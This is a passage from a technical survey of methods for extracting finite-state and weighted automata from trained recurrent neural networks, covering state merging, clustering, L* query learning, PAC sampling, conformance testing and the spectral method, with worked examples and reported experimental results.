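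Merrill and Tsilivis justify the similarity condition by considering a network with tanh units whose weights all grow without limit. Every entry of the hidden state then approaches −1 or 1. In the limit, they call the network saturated, and it has finitely many states and behaves as a finite automaton. Two different saturated states differ in at least one entry, so with d hidden units their cosine is at most 1 − 2/d. For 100 units this is 0.98, so a threshold of 0.99 keeps them separate.

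A real network is only approximately saturated. Let ε be an upper limit on the distance between a hidden state and its saturated version, after scaling both vectors to length 1. Merrill and Tsilivis prove that two states that pass the similarity test have the same saturated version if

√κ < √2 · (1/√d − ε)

With their values of d = 100 and κ = 0.01, this requires ε to be below about 0.03. They did not use the formula to choose κ in their experiments, because a very small value worked.

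They also state that the first condition preserves the automaton's answers on the sample. The condition can't guarantee this, because it compares the labels of two nodes without comparing those of their successors. The network with the cut-off at 0.01 is a counterexample. Suppose the tree comes from a single string of 40 b's. The network accepts the first 37 prefixes, from the empty string to 36 b's, and rejects the rest. All the hidden states are positive, so the method merges the accepted prefixes into one state and the rejected ones into another. The accepting state now has two transitions on b, one back to itself and one to the rejecting state. Since one accepting path is enough, the machine accepts 37 b's, a string in the sample that the network rejects. In this example the machine behaves like the saturated version of the network, whose h does not shrink.

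Papazov and colleagues' rule would detect this conflict because it also merges the successors. If any two of the accepted prefixes were merged, then after enough further b's an accepted prefix would be merged with a rejected one.

### The comparison with k-means

Merrill and Tsilivis tested their method on simple recurrent networks with 100 hidden units, trained on 100,000 strings of 100 symbols for each Tomita grammar. The networks were 100 per cent accurate on longer strings too. For each extraction, they built a prefix tree from 300 strings of ten symbols, half of them from the language and half random. They tested the extracted automaton on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols and repeated the extraction with five different samples.

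As a baseline, they applied k-means with 20 clusters to hidden states from the same kind of sample. They used majority votes to decide whether each cluster was accepting and which cluster each symbol led to, so the method combines clustering with the frequency rule.

| Grammar | State merging, mean accuracy | K-means, mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 99.62% | 57.35% |

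State merging and k-means did equally well on six of the seven grammars. On grammar 7, state merging found the correct automaton in three of the five runs, while the smallest k-means automaton had a single state and so gave the same answer to every string. This difference is large, but it comes from one grammar, and the experiment can't show whether the clusters or the majority votes caused it.

About 25 strings were enough for grammar 5. For grammar 7, a correct minimal automaton first appeared with 135 strings, but even 500 did not always produce one. On grammar 2, setting κ to 0.5 merged too many states and gave an automaton that accepted only the empty string. At 0.01, the automaton was correct but had many redundant states, which minimization removed. It is therefore safer to set κ too low than too high, as long as the sample is large enough for the remaining states to have all their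 transitions.

The length of training also made a difference. Merrill and Tsilivis compared a network for grammar 6 after two and after 20 epochs, or passes through the training data. Both versions were 100 per cent accurate on the development set, but the one trained for 20 epochs yielded a correct automaton from far fewer strings. For the first six grammars, the number of states before minimization also tended to fall as training continued, though it sometimes rose suddenly. They tentatively suggest that longer training increases the weights and brings the network closer to saturation. If so, the unminimized automaton reflects a change inside the network that does not show in its answers.

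### Splitting states to build transducers

In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) apply clustering and the frequency rule to much less tidy data, and add a way to resolve conflicts without discarding the less frequent transition. They extract transducers, which are finite-state machines that rewrite one string as another. For example, a transducer can turn "run" and the tags for third person singular present into "runs". They want an accurate transducer, so they train the network in a way that should make extraction easier.

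One method of extracting a transducer begins by aligning each input string with its output, so that every input symbol has a piece of output. A simple recurrent network is then trained to predict the next piece of output from its hidden state and the next input symbol, with a penalty on the weights that discourages updates that magnify differences between hidden states. The method records the trained network's hidden states on the training strings and on artificial strings, and K-means groups these states into clusters. The artificial strings are added because a transducer has no output for a string that requires a missing transition.

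Within a cluster, the same symbol may lead to several next clusters or outputs. If only one of these occurs more often than a set threshold, the method keeps it and drops the rest. If several do, the method trains a small classifier to separate the hidden states by what followed, and splits the cluster along the classifier's boundary. A split can create new conflicts in the clusters that lead to the split cluster, so the method checks those again. Ginn and colleagues based this step on the refinement procedure of Weiss and colleagues, and mention a 2022 method by Hong, Segre and Wang that merges states instead.

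Splitting can create many more states than necessary, as the shallow network shows. It starts with three equal cells, and each transition outputs "accept" or "reject". The middle cell splits by sign, and the outer cells then split repeatedly because their hidden states are different numbers of steps from the middle. If the sample is large enough for every conflict to exceed the threshold, the process ends with 11 states, with five positive and four negative states from the outer cells and two from the middle. This machine is deterministic and keeps every recorded transition, and minimization reduces it to the correct two states.

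Ginn and colleagues compare their transducers with those from OSTIA, an older algorithm that merges the nodes of a prefix tree without a neural network. OSTIA merges two states whenever no training example forbids it, so dissimilar states can end up together merely because the data contain no counterexample. The comparison uses the share of unseen strings for which the output is exactly right:

| Task | Data sets in the results | Better than both versions of OSTIA | Range of accuracy |
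|---|---|---|---|
| Inflecting words | 22 | 21 | 38% to 99% |
| Converting spelling to pronunciation | 15 | 15 | 6% to 60% |
| Modernizing historical spelling | 7 | 4 | 21% to 80% |

We can't credit the advantage over OSTIA to the hidden states alone, because the new method also uses a better alignment and artificial strings paired with the network's outputs. Leaving out the artificial strings lowered accuracy by up to eight percentage points in tests on inflection and pronunciation.

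The weaker results on pronunciation are plausibly due to the direction of reading. The c in "cat" sounds like k and the c in "cent" like s, but a network that reads from left to right and outputs a sound at each letter has to choose before it sees the next letter. Neither splitting nor merging states can then recover the distinction, because the hidden state at that point does not contain it.

The accuracies compare the transducers with the correct outputs, so they do not show how closely the transducers match the network. The training also did not produce especially compact machines. For Cebuano, the extracted transducer inflected 86.5 per cent of the words correctly, the same share as a handwritten one, but it had 280 states compared with 30.

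## Learning an automaton by asking the network questions

Quantization and state merging both group the network's hidden states, and their results depend on how they group them. A black-box method uses only the network's answers. The earliest one for recurrent networks dates from 1999. In *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Vahed and Omlin (2004) prefer it to clustering because clustering takes so much computation that its users limit the number of clusters or explore only part of the state space. The resulting automaton may then fail to match the network, perhaps even on the training set.

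Vahed and Omlin run the network on every string up to a chosen length and arrange the strings in a prefix tree, labelling each node by whether the network accepts its string. The Trakhtenbrot-Barzdin algorithm then goes through the tree level by level, merging a node with an earlier one if the labels in their subtrees agree as far down as both subtrees reach. For example, suppose the network accepts strings with an even number of a's, and the tree contains all strings of up to two symbols. The node b merges with the root because the network accepts both the empty string and b, rejects both a and ba, and accepts both b and bb. The node aa also merges with the root, and ab merges with a. This leaves the correct two-state automaton.

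*Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, 2019) cites Vahed and Omlin's experiments as evidence that a black-box method can achieve higher fidelity than clustering. That advantage can't hold against every clustering method, because the fidelity of some, such as k-means, depends heavily on the number of clusters.

The main drawback is the number of strings. If the smallest automaton for the network's language has n states, strings of up to 2n − 1 symbols are always enough to find it. For ten states, there are about a million such strings with a two-symbol alphabet and 1.7 billion with a three-symbol alphabet.

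### The observation table

*Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L\*, a more efficient algorithm that chooses each string based on earlier answers. It records the answers in an observation table. Each row represents a prefix, each column represents a suffix, and each cell shows whether the network accepts the prefix followed by the suffix. The prefixes in the upper part of the table represent states. The lower part contains every one-symbol extension of these prefixes that is not already in the upper part, and it supplies the missing transitions.

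The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the empty string as the only upper prefix and the only suffix.
2. Fill the empty cells with membership queries, which means running the strings through the network.
3. Check that the table is closed, meaning that every lower row is identical to some upper row. If one isn't, it represents a new state, so move it to the upper part, add its extensions below and return to step 2.
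4. Check that the table is consistent, meaning that two upper prefixes with identical rows still have identical rows after any further symbol. If some symbol separates them, add a new suffix, made of that symbol and the suffix on which the extended rows differ. Then return to step 2.
5. Build a hypothesis, an automaton with one state for each distinct upper row. A state accepts if its row has "accept" under the empty suffix.
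6. Make an equivalence query. If it produces a counterexample, a string on which the network and the hypothesis disagree, add that string and all its prefixes to the upper part and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

For an even number of a's, the first table has the empty string above, and a and b below. The network accepts the empty string and b but rejects a, so the table isn't closed. L\* moves a to the upper part and adds aa and ab:

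| Prefix | Part | Answer with empty suffix | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | upper | accept | Even |
| a | upper | reject | Odd |
| b | lower | accept | Even |
| aa | lower | accept | Even |
| ab | lower | reject | Odd |

The table is now closed and consistent, and the hypothesis is already correct after five membership queries.

L\* needs a counterexample to learn Tomita's fourth grammar, which excludes every string containing 000. The network accepts the empty string, 0 and 1, so their rows in the table are identical and the first hypothesis is a single state that accepts everything. The string 000 is a counterexample, so L\* adds 0, 00 and 000 to the upper part of the table and their extensions to the lower part.

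The table is still closed, but it isn't consistent. The prefixes 0 and 00 have the same row, yet after another 0 the network accepts the first and rejects the second. L\* therefore adds the suffix 0, which separates 00 from the empty string and from 0. Those two still share a row, but their extensions 0 and 00 now have different ones, so L\* adds the suffix 00 as well:

| Prefix | Part | Empty suffix | Suffix 0 | Suffix 00 | State |
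|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | upper | accept | accept | accept | no 0 at the end |
| 0 | upper | accept | accept | reject | one 0 at the end |
| 00 | upper | accept | reject | reject | two 0s at the end |
| 000 | upper | reject | reject | reject | garbage |
| 1, 01, 001 | lower | accept | accept | accept | no 0 at the end |
| 0000, 0001 | lower | reject | reject | reject | garbage |

The four distinct rows give the minimal four-state automaton. Filling the table requires answers for 19 different strings, whereas labelling every string of up to 2n − 1 = 7 symbols would require 255.

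If the network's language is regular and its minimal automaton has n states, L\* needs at most n equivalence queries, because every counterexample leads to at least one new state. The number of membership queries grows only polynomially with n, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample.

Long counterexamples still require many queries. One with 200 symbols over a 28-letter alphabet can add 200 upper rows and more than 5,000 lower ones. *A Quick Survey of Active Automata Learning* describes a remedy that Rivest and Schapire published in 1993. They found that adding a single suffix of the counterexample is enough, and that a binary search can identify it.

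Any two states of an L\* hypothesis differ in some column, so there is a continuation after which the network accepts one prefix and rejects the other. The states therefore reflect differences in what the network accepts, whereas the regions of a grid can depend on where someone drew the boundaries. If a hypothesis has 50 states, any automaton that accepts exactly the network's language needs at least 50, and possibly more.

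The result depends on the equivalence query, which is the hard step because there are infinitely many strings to test. If the search for counterexamples had missed 000, L\* would have returned the automaton that accepts every string. Researchers have tried comparing the hypothesis with the hidden states, sampling strings at random, and using a testing technique from software engineering.

### Comparing the hypothesis with the hidden states

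Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, answer membership queries with the network's output but use its hidden states to look for counterexamples. They coarsely divide the hidden-state space into regions, which act as the states of a second automaton, and explore these by breadth-first search while running the same strings through the hypothesis. The hypothesis is always minimal, so if both automata are correct, each region corresponds to exactly one state of the hypothesis.

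Two kinds of conflict can interrupt the search. One is a classification conflict, in which the network accepts the string that led to a hidden state but the hypothesis rejects it, or the reverse. That string is a counterexample.

A clustering conflict occurs when two strings, u and v, take the network to the same region but the hypothesis to different states. Because the states differ, some suffix s is accepted from one and rejected from the other. The method runs the network on u and v, each followed by s. If the network's classification of either extended string differs from the hypothesis's, that string is a counterexample. If both classifications match, the network also distinguishes u from v, so the region is too coarse, and the method splits it and restarts the search.

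In the shallow toy network, for example, h starts at 0.85 and moves to −0.644 on reading a. L\* proposes the correct automaton, with the states Even and Odd. At first the whole line is one region, which creates a conflict because the empty string and the string a are both in that region but lead to different states, Even and Odd. The empty suffix distinguishes these states, and the network accepts the empty string and rejects a, as the hypothesis predicts. The method therefore splits the region midway between 0.85 and −0.644, at about 0.103. The next search finds no conflict, so the method accepts the hypothesis.

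For most splits, Weiss and colleagues use a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. The boundary, which can be curved, separates the hidden state that caused the conflict from those that reached the region earlier. Each such split adds only one region, regardless of the number of hidden units.

With so few regions, the method can accept a small, wrong automaton too early. Weiss and colleagues therefore make the first split much finer. They cut the space along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting hidden states differ most, which gives up to 1,024 regions. They also supply one accepted and one rejected string and check every hypothesis against both.

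Every counterexample from this method is genuine, because the network has classified the string itself. But the method can also accept an automaton that disagrees with the network. For example, the version of the shallow network with a cut-off at 0.01 rejects every string of 37 or more symbols. The search takes the same steps on this version as before and accepts the two-state automaton, because it never follows h beyond the second symbol.

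### What the refinement found

Weiss and colleagues tested their method on LSTMs and GRUs, two types of recurrent network whose units control how much of the old state to keep. The method found the correct automaton in under two seconds for every GRU trained on one of the seven Tomita grammars. They then trained 54 networks on random languages with minimal automata of five or ten states, and allowed 30 seconds per extraction. In 36 cases, the method finished with an automaton for exactly the language they had trained the network on. In one other case, it returned a two-state automaton for a five-state language.

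As a baseline, Weiss and colleagues applied the grid of Omlin and Giles with only two intervals per hidden unit, which gave at least 2⁵⁰ cells even for the smallest networks. After 1,000 seconds, the search was incomplete and had often produced more than 60,000 states, and nearly all strings of 1,000 symbols ran into missing transitions. On the strings it did cover, the automaton was often over 99 per cent accurate. They suggest this may only mean that almost every hidden state had its own cell.

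A harder test used strings of letters and parentheses in which the parentheses balance. Random strings rarely contain balanced, nested parentheses, so they seldom refute a hypothesis. Weiss and colleagues ran L\* for up to 400 seconds on two networks, once with their own equivalence queries and once with random sampling:

| Network | Search for counterexamples | Fidelity on the training strings | Deepest nesting reached |
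|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | hidden states | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | hidden states | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

The search through the GRU's hidden states found ten counterexamples in about 50 seconds, and most contained only nested parentheses, such as ((())). Random sampling found two. K-means, with up to 100 clusters, gave automata that resembled the language up to nesting depth 3 but also accepted some unbalanced strings.

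Easier languages don't show this advantage. In Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022), *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, random sampling alone was enough for L\* to recover all seven Tomita grammars, in about ten seconds each. For grammars 3, 4 and 7, the paper's method also got its first counterexample from random strings, which had been added as a safeguard. K-means did as well as the paper's method on GRUs trained on five-state languages, but not on LSTMs or ten-state languages.

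The extended version also tests the method without the fine first split and the random strings. In most settings, the method then accepted the majority of L\*'s first hypotheses immediately, and fidelity dropped sharply. Gradual refinement is therefore not enough by itself, and the success on the Tomita grammars is weak evidence for its effectiveness.

The method's strongest results are the errors it exposed in networks that had seemed perfect. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognize simple email addresses, and it made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Extraction showed within seconds that the network accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds other than the one valid address the researchers had supplied.

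Another LSTM was trained to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them, and it too was perfect on its training and test sets. After 9.5 seconds, L\* proposed an automaton that exactly matched the intended language. After another 85 seconds, the equivalence query found that the network wrongly accepts aca11. A user who had stopped at the first proposal would have had an automaton with perfect accuracy but would not have seen this error. By the 400-second time limit, the automaton had grown to 118 states and agreed with the network on the whole training set and on over 99.9 per cent of random strings.

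L\* cannot tolerate noise, so it adds states to reproduce every irregularity it encounters. For the email network, it proposed a 134-state automaton after about three minutes, but this automaton did hardly better than chance on the training set. The individual counterexamples were more useful than the automaton.

### Random sampling with a guarantee

Random sampling needs no access to hidden states. Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, combined it with L\* and a statistical guarantee from the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The user chooses a largest acceptable error ε and a probability of failure δ. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it disagrees with the network on a string drawn from the sampling distribution. For the i-th equivalence query, the method draws

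r = (1/ε) · (i · ln 2 − ln δ)

strings, rounded up. If the network and the hypothesis agree on all of them, the method accepts the hypothesis.

If a hypothesis has an error above ε, the chance that it agrees with the network on r independent strings is below (1 − ε)ʳ, which is less than e^(−εr). With r chosen by the formula, this is at most δ/2ⁱ for the i-th query. The sum δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … is at most δ, so the probability of ever accepting a hypothesis with an error above ε is below δ, however many queries there are.

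For an error of 0.01 and a confidence of 0.95 (δ = 0.05), the first query requires 369 strings, the second 439 and the tenth 993. These numbers don't depend on the size of the network, the alphabet or the hypothesis.

Tomita's first grammar shows that the guarantee can mean very little. An automaton that rejects everything disagrees with a correct network on only one of the 1,024 binary strings of length 10. A sample of 369 random strings of that length has a (1023/1024)³⁶⁹, or about 70 per cent, chance of missing that string.

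This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the chance of accepting an automaton whose error is larger than ε. The automaton's error under this distribution is 1/1,024, or about 0.1 per cent, well within the permitted 1 per cent. Setting ε to 0.0009 would raise the first sample to 4,099 strings, and the automaton would then pass only about 2 per cent of the time. At length 20, the same approach would take about four million strings. Balancing accepted and rejected strings would take far fewer, if the user has a way to generate accepted ones.

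L\* would not propose this automaton for Tomita 1, because its first membership query shows that the network accepts the empty string. It would propose it for email addresses, since no string of zero or one symbols is an address, which is why Weiss and colleagues supplied a valid address. Their method refuted the next hypothesis in about three seconds, while random sampling could not refute it within the time limit. A PAC test with a few hundred uniformly random strings would very probably have accepted that hypothesis.

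Sampling can also work better than searching through hidden states. With a cut-off of 0.01, the shallow network disagrees with the two-state automaton on about half of random 50-symbol strings, so sampling such strings would refute the automaton almost at once.

Mayr also extracted automata from an LSTM that had learned the rules of a simple web shop, such as opening a session before adding a product to the cart. The network made only one error on 16,000 test sequences. Repeated extractions with ε and δ both at 0.05 gave six different automata, with 3 to 13 states. The network accepted a sequence in which a customer empties the cart and then buys its contents, but most of the automata rejected it. A 5 per cent tolerance easily allows such an omission, so a user reading one of the automata that rejected the sequence would not have discovered the network's fault.

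In *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Yovine and Visca use PAC learning of automata to check whether networks meet stated requirements. Any assurance this provides applies only to strings from the sampling distribution.

### Conformance testing

Software engineers face a similar problem when they have to check that a program behaves like a given state machine. Conformance testing constructs the test strings from the machine itself. In the W-method, which Chow published in 1978, each test string has three parts:

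- a string that leads to some state of the hypothesis, usually followed by one more symbol, so that the tests cover every transition;
- any string of up to k symbols;
- a suffix from a set that distinguishes all the states of the hypothesis from one another.

Suppose the hypothesis has n states and some automaton with at most n + k states describes the network exactly. If the network agrees with the hypothesis on all these strings, the two are equivalent. This guarantee requires a limit on the number of states but involves no probability distribution.

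Balanced parentheses show the benefit of building tests from the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is correct up to a nesting depth of 2 and rejects anything deeper. It has four states, including the garbage state, and the empty string, ) and )) distinguish them. One test string starts with ((, which leads to the deepest state, and adds another (, then ) as the free middle part and )) as the suffix. The network accepts the resulting string, ((())), but the hypothesis rejects it. With k = 1 and 28 symbols, the full test set has fewer than 10,000 strings and is certain to include this one.

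The number of tests grows roughly 28-fold each time k increases by 1, and the limit is already 7.7 million at k = 3. For the shallow network with the cut-off, the W-method finds the first error only at k = 35, because the test strings must be 37 symbols long. The middle part alone then has about 34 billion full-length variants. Randomized versions choose the middle part at random, which makes long tests feasible but removes the guarantee.

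A user can rarely justify a value of k for a neural network, because the number of states its behaviour requires is unknown. In practice, conformance testing is therefore a systematic way to look for counterexamples. Researchers in Graz have compared it experimentally with the other ways of answering equivalence queries.

### When the network's language is not regular

L\* is guaranteed to stop only if some finite automaton accepts exactly the network's language. Recurrent networks with unlimited precision can recognize languages for which no such automaton exists. For these languages, given perfect equivalence queries, L\* would keep producing larger hypotheses forever. The experiments on balanced parentheses show the start of such a series, with most counterexamples raising the nesting depth by one. The final number of states depends on when the user stopped the extraction and is not a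 property of the network. Later work nevertheless uses the series of hypotheses to infer a grammar.

A regular language can cause the same difficulty if its automaton is very large. For some networks, Weiss and colleagues found that the automata grew beyond 30,000 states. They set a time limit, after which they return the latest hypothesis. They also return the shortest counterexample available, because long ones often made the automaton grow without improving its match on other strings.

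Mayr limits the number of states and the length of the strings in membership queries, and calls the result Bounded-L\*. If the algorithm reaches either limit, its last hypothesis has usually just failed an equivalence query, so the original guarantee doesn't apply. But a hypothesis that disagreed with the network on only a few strings may still be a good approximation. If there were k disagreements among r strings, Mayr replaces ε by

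ε\* = [ln C(r, k) − ln δ] / (r − k)

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k strings out of r. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the tenth query uses 199 strings. One disagreement gives ε\* = 0.042, which is still within the original tolerance, while five give 0.127.

Mayr tried this on LSTMs that had learned their target languages badly. One was wrong on 43 per cent of test strings. All 20 extractions from it reached the limit of ten states, and they produced six different automata with 11 to 13 states. Each automaton differed from the network on fewer than 5 per cent of strings, so the network's behaviour was fairly simple even though it was mostly not the intended one. A second network, wrong on 33 per cent of strings, gave 11 different automata with 4 to 27 states, and all of them exceeded the 5 per cent tolerance.

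These differences arose even though the network was the same, because each run drew different random strings and so found different counterexamples. When no hypothesis is exactly right, the order of the counterexamples influences which approximation L\* has reached when it stops. Mayr considers this variation an unsolved problem and reports that other ways of choosing among the available counterexamples did no better than taking the shortest.

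## Probabilistic and weighted automata

The queries in L\* have yes-or-no answers, but a language model gives a probability for each possible next symbol. The probability of a whole string is the product of these probabilities along the string and the probability of stopping at its end. To extract a DFA, a researcher has to convert the probabilities into yes-or-no answers, for example by accepting every string with a probability of at least 0.01. The probabilities of all strings add up to 1, so at most 100 strings can reach that cut-off. A lower cut-off accepts more strings but still a finite number, so the DFA is only a compact list of the most probable ones.

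The researcher could instead accept a string if each of its symbols has a probability of at least 0.1 given the symbols before it. The accepted language can then be infinite, but a symbol with a probability of 0.9 counts the same as one with a probability of 0.1.

### Stochastic machines

One early method attached probabilities to the automaton's transitions. *Extracting stochastic machines from recurrent neural networks trained on complex symbolic sequences* (Tiňo and Vojtek, 1998) divided the hidden-state space into regions and recorded how often each transition between them occurred. For instance, if the network was in a region 100 times and the next symbol was *a* on 70 of those occasions, the transitions on *a* from that region have a total probability of 0.7.

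These frequencies come from the sequence the network reads, not from its predictions. If the network had predicted a with probability 0.5 on all 100 occasions, the machine would still contain 0.7. The machine therefore describes the sequence, sorted by the network's hidden states, rather than the network's output. CrySSMEx also records probabilities, but uses them as a sign that a region needs splitting.

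A machine built from a network's hidden states can show knowledge that is hard to see in the network's output. Tiňo and Köteles (1999), in *Extracting finite-state representations from recurrent neural networks trained on chaotic symbolic sequences*, found that training a network to predict the next symbol hardly changed the mean squared error of its output, although the network had learned a lot about the sequence. But a user who wants to know what a language model will predict needs a machine that reproduces the model's output.

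### What a weighted automaton computes

A weighted finite automaton (WFA) gives every string a number. With n states, it consists of a start vector α and an end vector β, each with n entries, and an n × n matrix M[x] of transition weights for every symbol x. The value of a string x₁x₂…xₘ is

f(x₁x₂…xₘ) = α M[x₁] M[x₂] … M[xₘ] β

where α is a row and β a column. The product adds up all the paths on which the automaton can read the string. Each path contributes the start weight of its first state, times the weights of its transitions, times the end weight of its last state.

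A probabilistic automaton is a WFA whose weights are probabilities. Its start weights add up to 1, and each state's end weight and outgoing transition weights together add up to 1. Marzouk and de la Higuera note that these automata are equivalent to hidden Markov models, a standard tool for modelling sequences.

| Automaton | Weights | Successors for a state and symbol | Situation after reading a prefix |
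|---|---|---|---|
| DFA | 0 or 1 | exactly one | in one state |
| Probabilistic, deterministic | probabilities | at most one | in one state, which gives the next-symbol probabilities |
| Probabilistic | probabilities | any number | a probability for each state |
| Weighted | any real numbers | any number | a number for each state, possibly negative |

A weighted finite automaton (WFA) has a matrix for each symbol and multiplies its state vector by that matrix when it reads the symbol. It is in effect a second-order recurrent network without the nonlinear activation function.

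Without its tanh, for example, the shallow toy network is a WFA with one state. Its start weight is 0.85, its end weight is 1, and its transition weights are 0.9 for b and −0.9 for a. For the string b, the WFA's value is 0.765 and the network's is 0.644. The WFA's value always has the same sign as the network's, so it can tell strings with an even number of a's from those with an odd number using one state, where a DFA needs two. The WFA also includes the shrinking of h, which the DFA leaves out.

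### The Hankel matrix and the spectral method

The spectral method builds a WFA from the Hankel matrix, a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every suffix. Each cell contains the network's value for the prefix joined to the suffix. L\*'s observation table has the same layout, but L\* needs a new state for every distinct row, whereas the spectral method needs one only for a row that is not a weighted sum of other rows.

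The function "number of a's" shows how much this matters. If a prefix contains n a's and a suffix contains k, their cell contains n + k. The rows for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on are all different, so L\* would never stop adding states. No DFA can represent this function, even with a number attached to each state in place of a verdict, because a finite number of states can give only a finite number of values. But the first two rows are enough to produce all the others, since

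n + k = (1 − n) · k + n · (k + 1)

The number of rows needed to produce all the others is the rank of the matrix, which is 2 here. Carlyle and Paz (1971) and Fliess (1974) proved that a WFA can compute a function if and only if the function's Hankel matrix has finite rank, and that the smallest such WFA has as many states as the rank.

The matrix is infinite, but a small block of it is often enough. The block H below uses the empty string and the string *a* as both prefixes and suffixes. The shifted block H[*a*] has the same rows and columns, but each entry is for the string with an extra *a* between prefix and suffix.

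| Prefix | H, empty suffix | H, suffix a | H[a], empty suffix | H[a], suffix a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| a | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The matrix for a has to turn the first block into the second, so that H · M[a] = H[a]. Writing matrices row by row, the inverse of H is [[−2, 1], [1, 0]], and therefore

M[a] = [[−2, 1], [1, 0]] · [[1, 2], [2, 3]] = [[0, −1], [1, 2]]

The start vector is the first row of H, which is (0, 1). The end vector is the inverse of H times the first column of H, which is (1, 0). Adding an extra b doesn't change any entry in the block, so M[b] is the identity matrix.

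| String | Vector after reading it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| a | (1, 2) | 1 |
| aa | (2, 3) | 2 |
| aaa | (3, 4) | 3 |
| aaaa | (4, 5) | 4 |

The automaton still computes the correct value for the string aaaa, which does not occur in either block. After n a's, the vector is (n, n + 1), where the first entry is the current count and the second is the count after one more a.

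In general, the method first factorizes the block as H = PS, where P has one column for each state and S has one row for each state. It then computes

M[x] = P⁺ H[x] S⁺

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. The example above is the case in which P is H and S is the identity matrix.

A trained network's values are never as exact as these. Suppose a network that counts a's returns 4.01 for aaaa. A block that also includes aa as a prefix and suffix then has rank 3, and an exact method would add a state to account for the error. The spectral method avoids this with a singular value decomposition, which writes the block as a sum of rank-1 matrices and gives the size of each. Here the sizes are about 6.88, 0.87 and 0.002. Dropping the third matrix leaves an almost perfect two-state automaton. With a real network, the sizes often fall off gradually,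 and the user has to decide how many matrices to keep.

### Extraction from string values alone

Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, applied the spectral method to trained networks without using their hidden states. They generated random strings, took prefixes and suffixes from them, and filled the blocks with the network's probabilities for the joined strings. With 800 prefixes, 800 suffixes and 23 symbols, the 24 blocks have about 15 million cells, although many cells correspond to the same string.

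The experiments used 48 synthetic data sets from PAutomaC, a competition in learning probability distributions over strings. The strings came from probabilistic automata and hidden Markov models with 6 to 73 states. The experiments also used two other data sets, one of English verbs spelled letter by letter and one of sensor readings of fuel consumption in trucks.

The main measure was perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probabilities to strings that are probable under a reference distribution. On the competition's test strings, the WFA's perplexity was close to the network's for all but two of the synthetic problems. On the problems tested with different numbers of states, WFAs with about 25 states did almost as well as those with 100.

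But this comparison measures how well the network and the WFA each match the source of the strings, and they can match it equally well while differing from each other. On problem 34, the two perplexities differed by about 0.1 per cent, yet the WFA gave negative values to 41 per cent of the test strings. NDCG, which compares the two models' rankings of the most likely next symbols, was at best 0.57 on that problem. In the table of results for the test strings, NDCG was above 0.9 on 28 of the 47 problems and below 0.8 on 12. These figures are the best from many combinations of rank and block size, chosen using the same strings, so a user who had to choose the settings in advance would probably get worse results.

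### Query learning with a tolerance

A spectral WFA can give a string a negative "probability" even when the network's outputs are valid probabilities. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) avoids this by adapting L\* to deterministic probabilistic automata. These automata also run faster than WFAs, because each step requires a table lookup instead of multiplication by a matrix.

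Each entry in their observation table is the probability of a symbol given everything before it. Whole-string probabilities would work poorly because they are close to zero for all long strings, which would make those strings look alike. At first, the columns are the single symbols and the end of the string, so each row is the network's next-symbol prediction after one prefix.

A network rarely makes exactly the same prediction twice, so ordinary L\* would give almost every prefix its own state. Weiss and colleagues therefore count two rows as equal if no entry differs by more than a tolerance t. Equality in this sense is not transitive. With t = 0.1, a probability of 0.50 equals 0.58, and 0.58 equals 0.66, but 0.50 does not equal 0.66. Their algorithm first groups the rows roughly and splits groups whose members have different successors. It then splits groups again until all rows in each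 group are within t of one another, and finally repeats the check on successors. Each remaining group becomes a state, whose probabilities are a weighted average over its members.

If the user stops the algorithm early, the automaton's next-symbol probabilities are still within t of the network's for every prefix in the table. But small differences can compound along a string. If the network assigns a probability of 0.6 to each symbol in a ten-symbol string and the automaton assigns 0.5, their probabilities for the whole string differ by a factor of about six.

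Weiss and colleagues tested the method on LSTMs and compared it with the spectral method and with n-grams, which predict the next symbol from the last n − 1 symbols. They built the n-grams from up to five million strings sampled from each network. The table shows word error rates measured against the network's top predictions, with the numbers of states in brackets. SPiCe is another sequence-prediction competition.

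| Network trained on | Query learning | Spectral method | Best n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cycle of nine states | 0% (9) | 0% (80) | 12.9% |
| a probabilistic version of Tomita 5 | 0% (4) | 0% (44) | 18.9% |
| SPiCe 0 | 8.4% (4,988) | 5.3% (150) | 9.6% |
| SPiCe 2, synthetic | 8.0% (962) | 26.3% (7) | 27.8% |
| SPiCe 4, English verbs | 30.1% (4,999) | 45.3% (450) | 9.9% |

When a small automaton generated the training data, query learning recovered its structure exactly. An n-gram can't do this for the first two languages, because the next symbol depends on the whole history. But on six of the ten SPiCe languages, including the English verbs, n-grams were far more accurate than any other method. On these six, query learning reached its limit of 5,000 prefixes and returned between 4,987 and 5,000 states, so it had merged almost none of them.

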